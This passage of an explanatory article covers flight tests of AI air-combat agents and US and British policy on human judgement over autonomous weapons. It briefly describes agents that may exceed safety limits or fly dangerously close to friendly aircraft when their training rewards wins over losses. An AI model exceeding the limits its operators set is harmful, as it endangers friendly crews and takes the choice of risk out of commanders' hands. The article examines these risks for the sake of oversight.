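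Pilots can trust an agent too much and sit through a reckless pass, or too little and interrupt a sound attack. Testers could ask pilots to take over whenever they thought the aircraft was in danger, then replay the fight in a simulator to see how often the aircraft would have been lost if the agent had kept control. Pilots whose trust was well calibrated would step in mostly when the danger was real.

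Close passes are likely to make pilots trust an agent less, even when it flies them accurately. Valpiani pointed out that F-16 and F/A-18 crews have had dozens of midair collisions over the past few decades. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, had warned that pilots would resist uncrewed partners unless fully satisfied that they were safe to fly with. Designers may therefore have to keep an agent further from other aircraft than its accuracy requires.

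### Tests since the first dogfights

AI-enabled systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. (CCA stands for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will fly with crewed fighters.) The best-known tests since the ACE dogfights had other aims, and none of them measured aggression:

| Test | Agent's task | Opponent | What it could show about aggression |
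|---|---|---|---|
| Have Remy, late 2025 | Evade a missile | A simulated missile | Nothing, as the agent had no one to attack |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | Intercept an aircraft using a real sensor | A live T-38 jet trainer | Very little, as no account describes the target fighting back |
| Have Holidays, April 2026 | Fly within limits set by the operator | None described | Whether an agent keeps to set limits |
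| VENOM, announced July 2026 | Fly a modified standard F-16 | None described | Nothing so far |

For Have Remy, Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simulation, and at least five of them flew the X-62A on about six flights. Each run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the agent exceeded a safety limit, according to Aerospace America. The team wanted to know whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations would fly the same way in a real aircraft. Participants agreed that they did over more than 100 test points, a count given in Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). The participants didn't publish how often the agents escaped, and in some scenarios escape was impossible.

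To turn left in one run, the agent banked right and pushed, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The manoeuvre left the crew floating out of their seats. It could be a good escape or simply an unpleasant one. Lockheed Martin hasn't published the reward, but if it included no penalty for discomfort, training would not have taught the agent to avoid the manoeuvre. An uncrewed aircraft wouldn't need such a penalty.

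In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), a Lockheed Martin executive says the AI's response to the missile would keep the pilot alive and preserve the aircraft. But survival didn't conflict with anything else the agent had to do. A test of aggression would add a target, so that the agent had to give up a shot to evade the missile.

In Have Heat, the agent did not have perfect information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, in which the agent located the T-38 with an infrared sensor. Search notes that such sensors can lose an aircraft that contrasts poorly with the sky. Repeating the test with a target that manoeuvred and fired simulated shots would show whether uncertainty makes an agent avoid head-on attacks. The published accounts of Have Heat do not give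 the angles or distances of the intercepts.

Have Holidays, which ran alongside it, is more relevant to rule-breaking. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the team put an outside developer's agent into the X-62A and tested improved safety rules meant to keep the agent within limits set by the user. He gives no figures for how often the rules had to intervene.

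VENOM mainly provides infrastructure for flight testing. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, while a pilot on board could take back control using a switch. The X-62A is one of a kind, so a group of converted F-16s should allow many more test flights. With enough flights, testers could fly the same agent repeatedly from the same starting positions and measure how its behaviour varies.

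DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which moves on to fights beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. A 500 ft separation rule matters much less at that range. A missile may need guidance from the aircraft that fired it, and the longer the agent keeps closing on the enemy to provide that guidance, the more it exposes itself to return fire. Testers could therefore measure aggression by how far the agent keeps flying towards the enemy after firing and how often it loses its own aircraft as a result.

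### What US and British policy requires

In the ACE flights, test pilots supervised every fight and nobody fired a real weapon. The main US policy on fielding an armed agent is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains judgement as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In a head-on pass, the aircraft are within gun range for only about two seconds, too short a time for anyone to realistically approve the shot. People therefore have to exercise their judgement earlier, when they choose the agent's reward, set its limits and send it to fight.

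The directive also requires tests showing that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents that adapt. The gamer Sungho beat Falco after fighting it several times, which shows why adaptation matters. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. Software changes require new tests to confirm that the safety features still work. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the military fields them.

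The Pentagon may soon change these requirements. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a decision flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

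The directive is mainly meant to prevent weapons from attacking targets their commanders didn't intend. It doesn't limit how many aircraft a commander may lose or set a minimum distance from an opponent, so an agent could pass every required test and still take risks like Falco's.

The directive may not count a dogfighting agent as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the directive's test as whether a system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If a pilot picks out one enemy aircraft and the agent attacks only that one, the agent might count as semi-autonomous, although it alone decides whether to attack head-on. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse these categories and suggests using the directive's update to tighten the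 definitions.

Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies the policy. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon must now notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, and explain why, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

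The United Kingdom places more emphasis on control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British position as "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". This wording could require more than the American wording, since a person can use good judgement in launching an aircraft and then have no control over it. In a dogfight the two may require much the same thing, because the fight is too fast for a person to direct. Human control would then mainly mean setting limits beforehand and being able to call the agent off between passes.

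### Risk in practice fights and in war

The training rules are meant to bring both crews home from a practice fight. ACE had people in both aircraft, so it had good reason to enforce the rules strictly. That reason doesn't apply when an uncrewed aircraft fights an enemy. A commander might then accept a near-collision, or even the loss of the aircraft, to stop a bomber from reaching a city.

Supporters of accepting more risk point out that uncrewed aircraft put no crew in danger and need no rescue if they are lost. When an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the effort to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. An enemy could also exploit a strict separation rule by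 flying straight at the agent.

One reason for caution is that people would still be nearby. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will fly with crewed fighters. An agent that was not penalised for near-misses in training might also fly dangerously close to a friendly aircraft. Senator Ruben Gallego has pressed the Pentagon on how it will prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies if it revises its autonomous weapons policy quickly, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

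In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, objects to removing people from lethal decisions at all. In Afghanistan in 2009, every report he received pointed to the same target. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he believes a person should still make the decision. His argument is mainly about ground combat, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and in structured airspace. The argument applies to air combat mostly when friendly and enemy aircraft are hard to tell apart, and much less to whether an agent should attack a known enemy from the front or from behind.

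Testing is a bigger obstacle to relaxing the rules. Safe flight under peacetime limits doesn't show how an agent will fly without them. CSIS wants the military to gain experience with autonomy in its own exercises, but an exercise against crewed aircraft can't include the manoeuvres the training rules prohibit. Testers would have to rely on simulators, which may leave out some of the dangers, or on uncrewed opponents, which would be expensive to lose.

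It would be safer to relax limits one at a time, according to what each one protects. Keeping clear of friendly aircraft and the ground matters as much in war as in practice flights. A commander could reasonably decide whether to relax the minimum separation from an enemy. The load limit falls between these cases, since briefly overloading an uncrewed aircraft to escape a missile may be better than losing it.

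Engineers may already have made that decision for the commander in training. In the earlier invented example, switching from patient manoeuvring to the head-on attack means losing 2.5 more aircraft for each extra win. A commander can judge whether that is worthwhile in a particular battle. But if the developer fixed the penalty for a loss years earlier and reported only the win rate, the commander won't know there was a choice.

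The commander is still responsible. Under the directive, those who authorise the use of these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). To take appropriate care with an agent, a commander needs to know how often it loses its aircraft and how close it flies to others. If the agent's weight on survival were adjustable, the commander could make an informed choice of setting, provided testers had measured its wins and losses at each one. Those measurements could go out of date if the agent kept learning after deployment.

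The Pentagon's buying methods could also affect how much risk its agents take. Two officials leading a new effort to adopt autonomous weapons wrote in October 2026 that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems are expanded, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Commanders in each region would also have more freedom to choose their own systems, which could help them find agents whose risk-taking suits their needs. But if the competitions count kills and ignore aircraft lost, they will favour agents that take more risks, for the same reason that selecting trained agents by their wins does.

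Commanders would then need to know how an agent performs after it enters service. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was deployed. The survey covered many kinds of tools, so it isn't evidence about air-combat agents specifically. Without such monitoring, a commander who had accepted a 10% loss rate might not learn that the real rate was 30% until many of the aircraft had been lost.
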